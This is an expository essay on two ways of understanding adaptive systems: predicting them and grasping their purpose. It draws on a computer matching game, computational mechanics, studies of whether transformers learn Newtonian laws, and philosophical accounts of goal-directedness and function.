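# Understanding a system's predictive rules and understanding the purpose of its behaviour

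## Two ways to understand one simple adaptive program

An adaptive system changes its behaviour in response to what it encounters, in a way that can help bring about some result. For example, a menu might move a user's recent choices to the top. An observer can understand such a system by working out which states it passes through and which rules determine what it does next, well enough to predict it, or by seeing what those rules are good for. This distinction appears in complexity science, control theory, psychology and the philosophy of biology, usually under other names. Most systems are complicated enough to blur it, so it helps to start with a very small one.

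Terada, Yamada and Ito (2013), in *An Experimental Investigation of Adaptive Algorithm Understanding*, had people play a matching game with a computer. Both players have the same three marks, say a heart, a spade and a diamond. In each of the published experiment's fifty rounds, both players secretly pick a mark, then reveal their picks at the same moment. Both score if the marks match, and neither scores otherwise. The computer follows only the most-recently-used rule, which is to choose whatever the user chose last. The same rule orders the list of recently opened files in many applications, and Terada and colleagues describe it as one of the simplest adaptive algorithms.

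### What the program does next

W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), an early textbook on the general theory of machines and control, defines a state of a system as any well-defined condition that an observer could recognise if it recurred. A running computer has an enormous number of such states, nearly all of them irrelevant to the game. The *state space* is the set of conditions a system can be in, distinguished only where the difference affects what it does next. This program has three, one for each mark the person could have made last: a heart, a spade or a diamond. A person who has just played spade, diamond, heart leaves the program in the same state as a person who has played forty hearts in a row, because the program will treat them identically from then on. *Adaptive Control Theory*, an article in the Encyclopaedia of Linguistics, Information and Control, similarly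 counts two descriptions of a controller as equivalent if they always predict the same run of successes and failures.

The *input* is what reaches the system from outside, here the mark that the person plays in the current round. A *predictive rule* gives the system's next output or state, or its probabilities, from its present state and input. The program needs two such rules. It plays the mark it has in memory, and then it replaces that mark with the one the person has just played. If h(t) is the person's mark in round t and c(t) is the computer's, then c(t) = h(t − 1). The first round has no predecessor, so the experimenters arranged for the computer to miss it every time. A short game might run like this:

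| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | heart | heart | spade | spade | spade | diamond |
| Computer | diamond | heart | heart | spade | spade | spade |
| Match | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no |

A predictive rule can be probabilistic. Terada and colleagues also built a noisy version of the program, which copies the last mark with probability 0.9 and plays each of the other two with probability 0.05. An observer who knows these probabilities will sometimes guess the next mark wrong, but will know how likely each mark is, which is all the rule determines.

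*Predictive understanding* is an observer's knowledge of the state space and the predictive rules. Someone who has it can say what the program would play in response to anything the person did. After a spade it plays a spade, whatever happened ten rounds ago. This knowledge is complete of its kind, but it doesn't include the score. Ashby says explicitly that such a description is concerned with "what happens, not with why it happens". One of his examples is a simple code that turns each letter into the next, so that CAT becomes DBU. The table of letters fully defines the change without referring to its cause. Someone could know the whole table without knowing whether the code was meant to hide messages or amuse children.

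### What the rule is good for

An observer has *purposive understanding* of a program when they recognize what result its rules serve and that the rules do serve it. In the matching game, the result is a match, and the most-recently-used rule produces matches when a person repeats their choices.

The computer's mark is always the person's mark from the previous round, so the two marks match exactly when the person repeats. The match rates that follow are calculated from this rule and leave out the first round. If the person repeats with probability r, the match rate is r. Someone who picks independently and at random among the three marks has a one in three chance of repeating their last mark, so their match rate is 1/3. A person who plays the same mark throughout gets a match every round, and a person who never repeats gets none.

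Terada and colleagues put a random player's score over fifty rounds at 16.67, a third of fifty. Their program always missed the first round, so 49/3, or about 16.3, is slightly more accurate. In the noisy version, a person who switches marks matches the computer by chance one time in twenty, so the match rate becomes 0.9r + 0.05(1 − r), where r is the proportion of rounds in which the person repeats the previous mark. The rate is 0.9 for a person who keeps the same mark, 0.05 for one who never repeats, and still 1/3 for a random player.

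Real players may well fall somewhere in between. Suppose someone chooses independently each round, playing hearts 80% of the time and each of the other two marks 10%. They repeat their previous mark with probability 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66, so the most-recently-used rule matches them in 66% of rounds. A cruder program that always played hearts would do better, matching them in 80%. But if the person always plays spades, the always-hearts program never matches, while the most-recently-used rule always does. The most-recently-used rule also never matches someone who plays heart, spade, diamond in strict rotation, although their play is easy to predict. Whether the rule is a good one therefore depends on who is playing.

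It also has no answer until somebody says what counts as winning. Suppose the person now wins the round when the marks differ and the computer wins when they match, which makes the game a three-mark cousin of matching pennies. Not a line of the program changes. It has the same three states, and every prediction that an observer could make before the change still comes true after it. The person's results are another matter:

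| How the person plays | Chance of repeating (r) | Person's success rate when a match pays | Person's success rate when a mismatch pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds one mark | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Picks at random each round | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Never repeats | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Under the first scoring, the program is an ideal partner for a player who keeps making the same choice. Under the second, anyone who has worked out the rule can beat the program by switching every time. Knowing the rule helps the player in both games, but it leads to opposite strategies.

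The program behaves the same way whatever its score because it never reads the score. *Adaptive Control Theory* distinguishes open-loop adaptive controllers, which choose a policy from what they can identify about their surroundings or the demand on them, from closed-loop ones, which measure how well their policies have performed and choose the next accordingly. The article compares a simple servo, a device that corrects its own error, with a human operator tracking a target. When the sign of the input is reversed, the servo starts to oscillate because its corrections now make the error worse, while the human reverses their own response in less than half a second. The most-recently-used rule is like the servo. The article notes a proposal to stop calling open-loop controllers adaptive. Terada and colleagues use a broader definition, under which a program adapts if its strategy changes with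 the user's input in pursuit of given goals, and the definition at the head of this section is similarly broad.

The same rule serves a different purpose outside games. Microchip's *Class 1*, a page from a chip maker's technical documentation, describes a simple register, a circuit element whose output is its input delayed by one time step, which is c(t) = h(t − 1) in hardware. A designer might want the delay so that a value is still there when the next part of the circuit needs it, and counting matches would be an odd way to judge the register.

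*Usefulness* is how well a rule does by a stated standard in a stated environment, so a judgement of usefulness is incomplete unless it specifies all three. *Adaptive Control Theory* similarly treats "adaptive" as a relation between a controller, the system it controls and the controller's purpose. The designer or the observer assigns that purpose "arbitrarily", so every controller is adaptive from some point of view. In its account of the control theorist Lotfi Zadeh, Systems, Man & Cybernetics (2015) likewise describes choosing a performance criterion as the necessary first step in the search for an optimal system.

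The article on adaptive control adds that once people agree on a point of view, well-defined procedures settle how adaptive a controller is. Usefulness is therefore not a matter of taste. In the matching game, if matches are rewarded and the person repeats 70% of the time, the rule succeeds in 70% of rounds, whoever does the calculation and whatever they think of the program.

### Having a purpose and recognising one

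A program can also be useful for something that isn't its purpose. One that copies the person's last mark provides an excellent record of their play, one round late, though nobody wrote it for that. A *goal* is a result that the system's own behaviour is organised to reach or keep. A *function* is the effect that a rule or part was selected or designed to have, or that it contributes to a larger system. The program in the cooperative game was designed to match the person, so matching is its function. Whether matching is also its goal is less clear, because the program would keep copying even after a thousand misses in a row, and theorists disagree about what it takes for a system to have a purpose.

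Whichever account of purpose is right, the program's purpose depends on the program, its history and its setting. Whether anyone has recognised that purpose depends on the observer, and the two questions are easy to confuse. Someone who sees the two columns of marks but never the score might get the rule exactly right and still take the program for a recorder or a mimic, missing the purpose its designer gave it.

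People also make the opposite mistake and see a purpose where there is none. In *Algorithm Understanding and Agency Perception* (2013), Terada, Yamada and Ito retell a story from the 1997 chess match between Garry Kasparov, then world champion, and IBM's computer Deep Blue. Late in the first game, the computer made a move so strange that Kasparov took it as evidence of superior intelligence. By their account, a bug had stopped the program from selecting a move, so it played one at random. Kasparov saw a purpose behind the move even though he knew very well how chess programs generally worked.

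Someone who claims to understand an adaptive program may mean that they can predict what it does or that they know what it is for. Evidence for the first claim is often poor evidence for the second, so each needs its own test.

The obvious test of predictive understanding is to ask the observer to predict the next mark after sequences they have not seen before. The observer's score in the game cannot replace this test because, as Terada and colleagues point out, a player can find the winning strategy just by choosing the same mark every time without thinking. This is the best play under the original scoring, but it reveals the least about the program's rule. If the player has only ever chosen hearts, then from the second round on "copies the last mark", "always plays hearts" and "plays the player's most common mark" all fit the record perfectly, and the player must switch marks to begin telling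 them apart. Terada and colleagues call the general problem ill-posed, in part because different strategies can produce the same history.

An observer could pass that test without error and still have shown no understanding of purpose. Given the table of marks, and told that matches count, they can calculate the match rate for any player. But the table does not show that matches count, and making more predictions from it would not reveal this. To test purposive understanding, a tester would have to ask observers which result the rule is there to produce, for which players it succeeds, and what would count as its failing. The experiment with the matching game did not test this, and had no need to, because the players knew from the start that the aim was to score together. In *Algorithm Understanding and Agency Perception*, Terada and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They write that identifying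 the algorithm reveals the law that governs the behaviour but does not directly identify the purpose. They leave open whether people get from one to the other by some leap of abstraction, or whether the two have no causal connection.

Purpose is also harder to test than prediction. *Intrinsic computation of a Monod-Wyman-Changeux molecule* (Marzen, 2017), a study of a model biological sensor, separates intrinsic computation, which concerns the structure of the smallest model that predicts a process as well as possible, from functional computation, which covers jobs such as estimating a past input or filtering a signal. Intrinsic computation is well defined, but the list of functional computations is endless, and Marzen reports that nobody had yet found a solid relationship between the two. A test of prediction can therefore check an observer's answers against what the system does next, while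 a test of purpose must first name a candidate result, which can't be read off the system's output.

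## Finding the states and the predictive rules, and testing them

The matching program came with its code, but more often an observer has only a record of what a system did and must work out from it which of the system's conditions are worth telling apart. Computational mechanics, a branch of complexity science that grew out of attempts in the 1970s and 1980s to model turbulent fluids, has a general method for this. In *The Origins of Computational Mechanics*, Crutchfield (2017) reduces it to one instruction: "Do not distinguish histories that lead to the same predictions of the future."

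### Causal states and the epsilon-machine

Take a source that emits one symbol at a time, with probabilities that may depend on what it emitted before. Two pasts x and x′ are equivalent if

P(future | x) = P(future | x′)

for every possible future, however long. A *causal state* is a class of pasts that are equivalent in this sense. An observer who knows which class the past belongs to can forget everything else about it and predict just as well. In the matching game, every history in which the person last played a heart falls into one class.

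*Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999) describes the classification as a series of finer and finer sortings. The observer first groups all pasts that give the same probabilities for the next symbol. Pasts in the same group may still give different probabilities for the next two symbols, so the observer splits those groups, then looks at the next three symbols, and continues until no group splits.

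Finding the causal states also gives the observer the predictive rules. The next symbol may be random, but together with the current causal state it determines the next one. The observer can therefore draw the states as circles joined by arrows and label each arrow with a symbol and its probability. This diagram is the *epsilon-machine*, the smallest model that predicts a process as well as its past allows.

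Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that no other way of grouping pasts predicts better than the causal states. Any grouping that predicts equally well must subdivide the causal states (ignoring pasts that have zero probability), so none is simpler. A grouping that is both as accurate and as simple must be the same set of states, though its labels may differ.

The proofs assume that the observer knows the exact probability of every finite sequence, that symbols and time steps are discrete, that the probabilities don't change over time, and that predictions use only the process's own past. No real record gives exact probabilities, and an adaptive system violates the last assumption because it responds to outside events. Researchers have still found the method useful for systems as different as cellular automata, dripping taps and the receptor molecule that Marzen modelled.

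### A process with two states

Suppose a device prints 0s and 1s. After a 1 it prints 0 or 1 with equal chance, and after a 0 it always prints 1. A stretch of output might read 1 1 0 1 0 1 1 1 0 1.

An observer who doesn't know the rule starts by sorting pasts according to their last symbol. After a 1, the next symbol is 1 about half the time, and after a 0 it is always 1. Looking further back doesn't improve the prediction, because 11 and 01 are both followed by a 1 half the time, 10 is always followed by a 1, and 00 never occurs. The process therefore has two causal states, A (the last symbol was 1) and B (the last symbol was 0). From A, the device either prints 1 and stays in A or prints 0 and moves to B, each with probability 1/2. From B, it always prints 1 and returns to A.

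The device enters B only from A, and does so after half of its visits to A, so it spends half as much time in B as in A. The weights are 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B, and the standard measures follow from them.

*Statistical complexity* is the average information needed to specify the current causal state. For weights p it is −Σ p log₂ p, which here gives (2/3 × 0.585) + (1/3 × 1.585), or about 0.918 bits. The *entropy rate* is the average uncertainty about the next symbol for an observer who knows the current state. This uncertainty is one bit in A, where the next symbol is a coin toss, and zero in B, so the entropy rate is about 0.667 bits per symbol.

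*Excess entropy* is the amount of information that the past shares with the future. Feldman, McTague and Crutchfield (2008), in *The Organization of Intrinsic Computation*, calculate it from how much more random a process looks to an observer with a short memory. An observer who ignores the past sees 1s two-thirds of the time and 0s one-third, which gives 0.918 bits of uncertainty per symbol. Remembering one symbol lowers this to the true rate of 0.667, and remembering more doesn't lower it further. The excess entropy is therefore 0.9183 − 0.6667, or about 0.252 bits.

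Crutchfield, Ellison and Riechers (2013), in *Exact Complexity*, match each such measure with the question it answers:

| Question | Measure | Value for the two-state device |
|---|---|---|
| How random is the process? | Entropy rate | 0.667 bits per symbol |
| How much information does it store? | Statistical complexity | 0.918 bits |
| How much of the future can an observer predict? | Excess entropy | 0.252 bits |
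| How much must an observer extract to know the state? | Synchronisation information | 0.918 bits |

The process stores 0.918 bits about its past, but the past and future share only 0.252 bits, because the future doesn't always reveal which state the device was in. If the next symbol is 0, the device must have been in A. If the next symbol is 1, which happens two-thirds of the time, A and B are equally likely, and later symbols don't help to tell them apart. The observer still has to keep track of the state, because the predictions differ between the two states.

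The example also illustrates the optimality theorems. An observer could split A in two, according to whether the symbol before the last 1 was a 0 or another 1. The three resulting states have equal weights, so tracking them takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits, without improving the predictions. Merging A and B would need no memory, but the uncertainty would rise from 0.667 to 0.918 bits per symbol.

With a finite record, the observer has to judge whether two pasts really lead to different futures or only seem to. In a record of 300 symbols, the pasts 11 and 01 each occur about a hundred times, so the estimated chance of a 1 after each past has a standard error of about 0.05. If the true chances were 0.5 and 0.6, the observer could easily miss the difference and merge two states that should be separate.

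### When the system takes inputs

Unlike the two-state device, which runs by itself, the matching program responds to a person. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) extends the method to systems that respond to inputs. A past is now a joint record of inputs and outputs, and two pasts are equivalent if they give the same probabilities for future outputs under every sequence of future inputs. The resulting machine is called an epsilon-transducer. Optimality theorems hold for it too.

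Leaving out the inputs can make the program unrecognisable. The next table treats the computer's marks as a process in their own right, with the person's marks hidden:

| How the person plays | Causal states in the computer's marks | Statistical complexity | Entropy rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always hearts | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Heart, spade, diamond in rotation | 3 | 1.585 bits | 0 |
| At random | 1 | 0 | 1.585 bits per round |

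From the output alone, the same program looks like a constant, a clock or a three-sided die, depending on how the person plays. Each description is correct for the program and the player together. When the observer includes the person's marks, the program's three states explain all three cases and leave no uncertainty about what it will do next. In the noisy version, which copies the last mark with probability 0.9, about 0.57 bits of uncertainty per round remain, however much the observer knows about the person's play.

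### Testing a candidate rule

A rule with enough exceptions can fit almost any record. The simplest safeguard is to set aside part of the record, choose a rule using the rest, and test how well it predicts the part that was set aside.

With the two-state device, someone who always guesses 1 is right two-thirds of the time. Someone who knows the whole epsilon-machine is always right when the device is in B and right half the time when it is in A, which also comes to two-thirds. Counting correct guesses therefore can't distinguish complete knowledge of the rule from almost none. In a better test, the observer states probabilities and receives a penalty of −log₂ of the probability they gave to the symbol that appeared. In the long run, the observer who knows the machine averages a penalty of 0.667 bits per symbol, and the one who always gives 1 a probability of two-thirds averages 0.918.

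Unseen data from the same source only checks the rule in the conditions that the source happens to produce, so holding back half of an all-hearts game would not help. The observer has to choose inputs for which the rival rules make different predictions:

| Person's marks so far | Most-recently-used | Most frequent | Always heart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart, heart | heart | heart | heart |
| Heart, heart, spade | spade | heart | heart |
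| Heart, heart, spade, spade, spade | spade | spade | heart |
| Heart, heart, spade, spade, spade, diamond | diamond | spade | heart |

If the computer plays a spade after heart, heart, spade, its rule can't be "most frequent" or "always heart". If it plays a heart, its rule can't be "most recently used", and two more spades will separate the remaining two. If a diamond follows those spades, all three rules predict different marks for the next round. An observer learns more from these six marks than from fifty hearts, because after fifty hearts all three rules still predict a heart.

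Choosing the inputs doesn't alter the system itself, and some rival rules can be distinguished only if the tester interferes with something that never varied independently in the record. Suppose the person had decided on each mark by turning over a card, and the computer had a camera pointed at the cards. "Copy the last mark played" and "copy the last card turned" would make identical predictions as long as the person played the mark shown on the card. To distinguish the rules, the tester could have the person turn over a spade and play a heart. With access to the program's memory, the tester could also change a stored heart to a spade between rounds. The most-recently-used rule predicts that the computer will then play a spade, although the person's last mark was a heart.

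Such tests are still necessary with causal states, despite the name. Shalizi and Crutchfield say they use the weakest available notion of cause, on which a cause is whatever the effect always follows, and they replace "always follows" with a statement about probabilities. If cards and marks always agreed in the record, an epsilon-machine built from it would predict the game perfectly but would not show which of the two the program was reading.

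### How much evidence a noisy rule needs

Suppose someone believes a program always copies the last mark, but it fails to in 10% of rounds. The chance that it copies the mark in n rounds in a row is 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.052 for 28 rounds and 0.047 for 29. So 29 rounds are needed before a rule that is wrong 10% of the time has less than a 5% chance of looking perfect. For a rule that is wrong 1% of the time, the same standard requires 299 rounds. The number needed is roughly three divided by the error rate.

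That calculation assumes the errors are spread evenly. If the program goes wrong only after a spade, only the rounds that follow a spade can reveal the fault. In a game like the one Terada and colleagues ran, a person who divides fifty rounds equally among the three marks gets about sixteen such rounds. A program with a 10% chance of failing in each of those rounds would show no failure in about 19% of games. Testing each of the three states to the 5% standard would take at least 87 rounds.

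Noise also means that one wrong prediction no longer refutes a rule. Suppose the most-recently-used rule and "always heart" both have the noise Terada and colleagues used, and the person has just played a spade. The most-recently-used rule gives the computer a 0.9 probability of playing a spade, and "always heart" gives it 0.05. A spade then favours the most-recently-used rule by 18 to 1, and two such rounds favour it by 324 to 1. An observer can quickly reach a firm conclusion this way, but only about the rules they thought to compare.

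### Behaviour and internal workings

In 1956, the mathematician Edward Moore studied what an experimenter can learn about a finite machine by choosing its inputs and reading its outputs. If two machines give the same outputs for every sequence of inputs, no experiment of this kind can distinguish them, however different they are inside. Moore also proved that for any experiment on a machine, there is another machine that would give the same results but behave differently in some further experiment. A program that copies the last mark for a thousand rounds and then switches to hearts is a simple example of such a rival. Only an assumption from outside the experiment, such as a limit on the number of states, can exclude every such rival.

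It is easy to build different machines that always behave identically. One version of the matching program could store only the last mark, while another could store the whole game and read the final entry. Shalizi and Crutchfield note that a model's internal states can be elaborated without changing its output. The epsilon-machine is chosen by convention because it is the smallest description of the behaviour, but the device need not contain parts that correspond to the epsilon-machine's states.

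Someone who can say what a system would do for any input has *black-box knowledge* of it, which is all that predictive understanding needs. *White-box knowledge* is knowledge of the procedure inside, including what it stores and how its steps feed into one another. Anyone who has the full procedure can run it to find the behaviour, but different procedures can produce the same behaviour. Engineers often work between the two by assuming a family of mechanisms, then using data to choose among them.

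Even a complete procedure does not determine what its parts represent. With the names removed, the matching program has one variable, which receives the person's mark and passes it to the output. This variable could be called a forecast of the person's next mark, in a program whose goal is to match, or the mark the person is least likely to play next, in a program whose goal is to avoid matching. Both labels fit every line of the code, and choosing between them requires a further assumption about what counts as a forecast or a goal.

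### Variables left out of the state space

A rule can also pass its tests because the observer has mistaken a missing variable for noise. For example, two people might share the keyboard, each equally likely to play in any round, while the program keeps a separate memory for each. Both choose their marks at random. An observer who records the marks but not who played them will find that the computer copies the previous mark in two-thirds of rounds. It always does so when the same person plays twice running, and does so by chance in a third of the other rounds. The rule "copies the last mark with probability 2/3" will keep giving the right frequency on new data as long as the two people go on sharing the keyboard in this way.

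If one of them leaves, the computer starts copying every time. The observer's rule was accurate for the variables it included, but the original scores did not reveal the one it lacked. Crutchfield recalls a similar difficulty in early work on recovering equations of motion from measurements. By 1987 it was clear that the method worked well when the researcher happened to choose a suitable mathematical representation, but otherwise failed badly and gave no indication of where to look for a better one.

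### Good prediction without the underlying law

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, and could predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation later explained the ellipses and also applied to problems unrelated to orbits. A system that has learned only to predict could have learned rules like Kepler's without learning the more general law that explains them.

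Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. They used Newton's laws to simulate ten million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and trained a network of 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. A hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was roughly a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets stay where they are.

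The researchers then examined how the network generalises from very little data, with a method they call an inductive bias probe. They pick a set of states that the network might have learned and invent many small tasks in which the right answer depends only on the state. For each task, they briefly train a copy of the network on a few examples, then check its answers on other inputs. If the network uses those states, it should give the same answer to two inputs that lead to the same state, and should usually give different answers when the states differ. The probe scores these two tendencies separately, because a network that gave the same answer to every input would score perfectly on the first. A perfect score is 1, and an uninformative model would score 0.

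For the orbits, the state consisted of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets of 100 examples each, and found that the network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones. They also trained it to predict the gravitational force on each planet. When they supplied the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly.

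On a larger set of solar systems, they used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best described the network's force predictions. The program found a different law for each of five samples, and none was Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the two masses, and left out distance and the other mass. The same program found Newton's law all five times when applied to the predictions of a simple comparison model that had access to the true states, so the task was feasible.

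Results were more mixed in two smaller worlds. In one, a walker moves left, moves right or stays put on a row of positions. Every network learned to predict legal moves without error. With five positions, the transformer scored 0.48 for treating the same position alike and 0.68 for telling different positions apart, while an LSTM, an older type of network that carries a running memory, scored 0.78 and 0.92. The other world was the board game Othello, in which the networks' preferred moves were legal at least 99% of the time. On the same two measures, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62, while a transformer with no prior training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84.

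When an Othello network reconstructed the board incorrectly, the incorrect board often allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The networks also confused two different boards more often if the legal moves were the same. Shalizi and Crutchfield's theory explains why ignoring such differences can be enough to predict the next move. Causal states are the smallest adequate set only for predicting futures of every length, so an observer who needs to predict just a few steps ahead can merge states that differ later on.

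The networks had learned something about the board. When Vafa and colleagues trained them to predict which colour had more tiles, the transformer already trained on Othello moves was right 95.6% of the time, against 75.4% for one without that earlier training. The probe also requires the researcher to propose the states in advance, which Vafa and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. It can show that a network doesn't generalise from Newton's states, but not what the network relies on instead. In a small trial, three language models from 2025 also gave mostly poor force estimates. The models weren't told that the numbers were forces, and the trial is weak evidence about the more capable models that have followed.

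Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the failure to how the orbit experiment represented positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol, so at the start of training the network had no information about which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned the layout of space only roughly. Without accurate distances, a network can't apply a law in which force depends on distance.

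They trained new transformers on a simpler set of orbits, using ordinary numerical coordinates and adding small errors to the inputs so that the networks learned to cope with their own mistakes. Then they varied how many past positions a network could use, and checked how well a linear formula could read different quantities from its internal activity. A value of 1 would be a perfect reading:

| Past positions available | Reading of the force | Reading of the ellipse's shape |
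|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Under Newton's law, two successive positions a short time apart are enough to determine the next one. A network limited to two positions came to represent the force almost exactly, while one given a hundred represented the ellipse. The network given a hundred positions predicted more accurately, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise, so choosing between the networks by accuracy would have favoured Kepler's description over Newton's.

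Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is "necessary but not sufficient" for a model of the world, but their evidence for a Newtonian network is narrower than this suggests. All their planets orbit a central body of the same strength, so the force depends only on position, whereas the suns in the earlier experiment had different masses. A linear formula can also show that a quantity is present in a network without showing that the network uses it, as Vafa and colleagues had already pointed out.

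An ellipse predicts a planet's positions well as long as nothing disturbs its orbit. Liu and colleagues expect a network that represents forces to work better in unfamiliar situations, but they describe this as speculation and did not test it. One test would be to give a planet a sudden push halfway round its orbit. Two positions later, the short-memory network would be using only positions from the new orbit, while the other network would still be fitting a single curve to points from two ellipses.

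## What it means for a rule to have a purpose

An observer who knows the matching program's three states and its copying rule can predict every mark it will play. To say what the rule is for, the observer also needs some idea of what makes something a purpose. Philosophers, biologists and engineers have looked for purpose in a system's behaviour, its history, the larger system it belongs to, and the way an observer chooses to describe it. They could agree on what the most-recently-used rule does and still disagree about what, if anything, it is for.

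### Purpose as a pattern in behaviour

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) was an early attempt to define purpose for both animals and machines. It called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite relation to some other object or event. The paper argued that such behaviour generally needs negative feedback, in which signals from the goal show how far off the object still is and restrain movements that would overshoot. A target-seeking torpedo works this way. A clock's behaviour isn't purposeful by this definition, even though somebody designed the clock for a purpose, because its movement has no final condition to reach.

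The most-recently-used rule does not look like a feedback device, because it only copies. But suppose an observer numbers the marks 0, 1 and 2, counting in a circle so that 0 comes after 2, and defines the error e(t) as the person's mark minus the computer's. The observer can then write the rule c(t + 1) = h(t) as

c(t + 1) = c(t) + e(t)

so that the program corrects its mark each round by exactly the amount it was off. Nothing about the program has changed. Rosenblueth and colleagues studied only how an object's output relates to its input and deliberately left out its internal organisation, so their method can't separate a program that copies from one that measures its error and removes it. On their definition an observer may call matching the program's goal.

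They also graded purposeful behaviour by how much prediction it involves. An amoeba only follows the source it is reacting to, whereas a cat runs towards where the mouse is about to be. The matching program is closer to the amoeba, because it always stays one step behind someone who plays heart, spade and diamond in rotation.

Later writers tried to say more exactly what the observer should look for. Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) defined a relation called directive correlation. It involves a response, the circumstances the response meets, a result, and an earlier condition that influences both the response and the circumstances. The response is directively correlated with the circumstances if the two vary together so that they produce the result for every value of the earlier condition within some range, and no other pairing of them would produce it.

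In the game, the earlier condition is the person's last mark, the response is the computer's next mark, and the circumstance is the person's next mark. When the person keeps choosing the same mark, their last mark determines both next marks so that they match. Had it been a spade, both next marks would have been spades. When the person picks at random, their last mark has no influence on their next one, so the correlation disappears, even in rounds where the marks happen to match. Sommerhoff was more interested in results than in the movements that produce them. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* quotes his remark that to list animals' responses in experiments "is to list the goals rather than the movements". An experimenter who notes that a rat pressed a lever has recorded a result, whichever paw the rat used.

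The idea of plasticity comes from the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, and *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology* (Kodaj) traces it to a 1947 work. Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science, combined it with persistence. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) explains that a system is plastic if it can reach the goal by different paths and from different starting points, and persistent if internal adjustments keep it on course when something disturbs it. Nagel's example is the water content of human blood, which stays near 90% because the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it at rates that depend on the current concentration.

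With a player who holds one mark, the matching program passes both tests. All nine combinations of stored mark and held mark lead to unbroken matches by the second round, and if a tester then changes the stored mark, the program misses once and goes back to matching. But with any player, the computer's mark equals the person's previous mark from the second round on, and this relation also returns one round after a disturbance. "Repeat the person's previous mark" therefore passes the tests with every player, while "match the person" passes them only with a player who settles on one mark. An observer who took the most dependable result to be the rule's purpose would name the rule itself.

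### Missing goals and marbles in bowls

Behavioural accounts can attribute a purpose to some systems that fail to achieve it. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe machines that overcorrect, so that each overshoot sets off a larger one and the machine misses its target. They compare these machines to patients with a disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. When asked to bring a glass of water to the mouth, such a patient is still guiding the hand towards the mouth, but it swings wider and wider until the water spills.

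A goal that doesn't exist cannot send signals. Okasha's example is a salmon swimming home to a stream that has dried up, and the philosopher Israel Scheffler's is a cat waiting at a mousehole with no mouse inside. The matching program is in a similar position with someone who never repeats, because no match ever occurs.

A defender can appeal to what the system would have done in other conditions. The cat would have pounced if a mouse had come out, and the program would have matched if the person had repeated. But the defender must then justify the choice of conditions. The program would also have missed every round if the person had rotated the marks, and its behaviour gives no reason to think its goal is revealed by play against someone who repeats rather than someone who rotates. Okasha thinks that actual behaviour leaves the goal heavily underdetermined and that theorists do better to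 look inside the system. Richard Taylor, another philosopher, attacked the 1943 proposal so thoroughly that Rosenblueth and Wiener wrote in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* that they could find little in their paper to which he did not "emphatically object".

Some behaviour passes the tests when there seems to be no goal at all. A marble in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom from any starting point, and returns there after a push. Nagel tried to exclude it with a condition he called orthogonality, which requires the variables that govern the system to be independent of one another. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, tries several versions of this condition, and some further ones, against real and imaginary equilibrium systems:

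| Condition on a goal-directed system | Bedau's counterexample |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern it | A pendulum on a rubber band passes, because gravity and temperature both affect it |
| It has at least two independent restoring forces | A steel pendulum above a magnet passes |
| The restoring forces are also coordinated | The kidneys and muscles fail, because each responds only to the blood |
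| Its restoring forces are independent of the disturbing ones | Most real goal-directed systems fail, because they balance one against the other |
| Its own structure produces that balance | The marble passes, because breaking the bowl destroys the balance |
| The link from disturbance to correction is indirect | A pendulum passes if its length depends on traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge |

Bedau concludes that the marble is not goal-directed because nothing benefits from its coming to rest, not because it is too simple. He imagines a creature whose sense of balance comes from an organ like a marble in a bowl. The marble would move just as before, but its movement would now have a function and form part of a goal-directed system.

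On this view the matching program gets the purpose of matching from the people who want matches, and loses it if they want mismatches. Bedau's account depends on a theory of which things can benefit. He holds that water is good for a plant but not for the whirlpool in a draining bath, although both need it to continue, because only the plant has interests of its own. Explaining why only the plant has interests would take a theory of value, which he doesn't offer. A defender of the behavioural approach could instead accept the marble as a very simple goal-directed system and use a numerical measure to place it near the bottom of a scale. Nagel resisted including every equilibrium system because he thought nearly everything would then count as goal-directed, and the concept would no longer distinguish some systems from others.

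### Purpose as the reason a rule is there

Historical accounts don't give the marble a purpose, because they define purpose by how a system came to be as it is. *Teleological Notions in Biology* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1996, revised 2026) sets out Larry Wright's analysis from the 1970s, in which the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Nothing achieved by being at the bottom of the bowl explains why the marble is there. The game's designers included the most-recently-used rule because they knew that it matches people who repeat themselves, so matching is its function.

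Something can fail to perform its function and still have it. A heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, because pumping explains why animals have hearts. Likewise, the program keeps its function against a player who never repeats. If a typing error made it copy the mark before last, that would be a malfunction, even if some players then happened to match it more often.

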